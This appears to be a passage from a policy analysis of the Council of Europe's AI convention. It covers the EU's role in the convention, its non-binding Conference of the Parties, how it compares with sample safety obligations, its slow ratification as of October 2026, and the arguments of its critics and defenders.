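Article 27(2) requires parties that belong to the EU to apply EU rules "in their mutual relations". For example, France could not rely on the convention to avoid an AI Act duty it owed Germany. The clause also covers countries such as Norway to the extent that EU market rules bind them. Unlike the December 2023 draft, the final version bars EU members from undermining the convention's purpose or its full application to other parties.

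EU law also affected the timetable. Hoxtell reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the member states gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiations began only in the spring of 2023.

### A conference that can only recommend

The Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a seat, supervises the convention. Under Article 23 it can discuss problems, propose amendments and make "specific recommendations", which are not binding. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The convention sets no fixed schedule for the Conference's meetings. Each party must report on its actions within two years of joining and periodically afterwards.

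Article 29 of the convention leaves disputes to negotiation or "any other peaceful means". In 2022 the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions worked from a draft that also named binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice as options if the governments concerned agreed, but the final text mentions neither.

This design avoids the objections that European constitutional courts have raised to other treaties, because the conference cannot make decisions that take effect inside a country. Political preference explains the weak supervision better than those objections do. The Council of Europe's convention on violence against women has an independent group of experts that can visit countries, and its members' constitutions did not prevent that. Switzerland, for example, asked in 2022 for as much freedom as possible in designing national mechanisms for the AI convention,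 and Article 26 of that convention leaves oversight to bodies that each party chooses.

The negotiators also postponed a dispute over the EU's votes. The December 2023 draft would have given the EU one vote for each member state that was also a party. The final text leaves the matter to rules of procedure that the Conference of the Parties must adopt by consensus, so any party could block the 27 votes the EU wants.

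### What the convention requires on the five obligations

| Sample obligation | Closest provision in the convention |
|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Article 16(4): consider whether certain uses of AI need a ban or moratorium |
| Limits on research and model weights | None on publication or release as such |
| Inspection of private facilities | Article 26: national oversight bodies, with no international inspectors |
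| Binding decisions by an international body | Article 23: recommendations only |
| Incident notification | Article 25(2): exchange relevant information "as appropriate" |

The December 2023 draft would have required each party to create mechanisms for imposing bans. The final version requires a party only to assess the need for a ban on AI uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

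The information clause comes closest to one of the sample obligations. It covers risks in research and private companies, but it sets no deadline and does not define a serious incident. A government that learned of a dangerous failure in a private laboratory could decide that sharing the information was not appropriate.

### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, the EU's. Albania, the newest signatory, signed in June, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

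No EU member state has signed separately. A Council of Europe leaflet lists all the G7 countries as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy count only because the EU signed. As long as the EU treats the subject as its exclusive power, 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members cannot help bring the convention into force. At least three of the four missing ratifications must come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

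When the EU has exclusive power over a treaty's subject, fewer countries can ratify the treaty. The cybercrime convention opened in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004, after Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania had ratified it. Four of those five countries now belong to the EU. If all four had already been members and the Union had held exclusive power over cybercrime, they could not have ratified the convention themselves. The Union could reverse this effect for the AI convention by letting its member states join too, the fallback that France requested.

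None of the six larger signatories outside the EU had ratified by October 2026.

| Country | Signed | Main domestic step before ratification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 September 2024 | Two-thirds of the senators voting, if the president submits it as a treaty |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | 21 sitting days before Parliament |
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Parliament's consent if the treaty is especially important or needs legislation |
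| Canada | 11 February 2025 | 21 sitting days before the House of Commons, by government policy |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | The Diet's approval if the treaty needs legislation or is politically important |
| Switzerland | 27 March 2025 | Parliament's approval, with a possible referendum |

These procedures do not explain the delay. The British government could complete its parliamentary step in a few months and, if existing law is adequate, would not need a new statute. The Swiss government has at least announced a plan. In February 2025 it decided to ratify and ordered draft legislation for public consultation by the end of 2026.

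Soon after the United States signed the convention, the R Street Institute, a think tank that supports it, wrote that the Senate would have to consider it and that the Biden administration had announced no timetable. Biden left office four months later. President Trump has since rejected limits on AI development, so he is unlikely to seek the Senate's consent. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht's view that international instruments cannot bind an American government that regards control over domestic AI as a strategic necessity. This is a reasonable prediction about the current administration, but it is wrong as a statement of law, since the United States can bind itself by ratifying.

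Under Article 30, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the last of the four missing ratifications came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

### A hollow text, or the price of a treaty?

Critics think the negotiators gave away too much. The National Law Review article calls the result "more of a declaration than a binding treaty". The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text does not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*. During the talks, campaign groups had asked governments to cover both sectors equally and reject blanket exemptions for security and defence, in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*.

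Defenders answer that a stricter text would have attracted fewer countries. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* notes that human rights treaties with more rigid provisions tend to win fewer ratifications. Hoxtell found that many EU governments, including France and Germany, preferred wide membership to an ambitious text. They could accept a weaker text because the AI Act already applied stricter rules at home. Hoxtell thinks the exemptions will probably limit the convention's effect but that its flexibility makes it easier to join and to adapt to new technology.

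Stoyanova defends the convention's substance as well as the compromise, arguing that general wording does not necessarily mean weak obligations, because parties must read the convention together with human rights law. Its principles could help courts decide how existing rights apply to AI. This is plausible for the European Court of Human Rights, which often consults other treaties to interpret its own. Such interpretation would help someone challenging a government's use of AI much more than someone worried about a dangerous training run.

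The convention has had little immediate effect, as its critics say. The only party that has ratified it already had a stricter law, and a government can meet many of its duties by keeping the laws it has. The defenders' argument depends on wide membership, which the convention has not yet achieved. The cybercrime convention had four ratifications after a similar period and now has around 80 parties, so a slow start does not rule out wide membership. But negotiators made the AI convention flexible mainly to keep the United States involved, and American ratification now looks unlikely before 2029.
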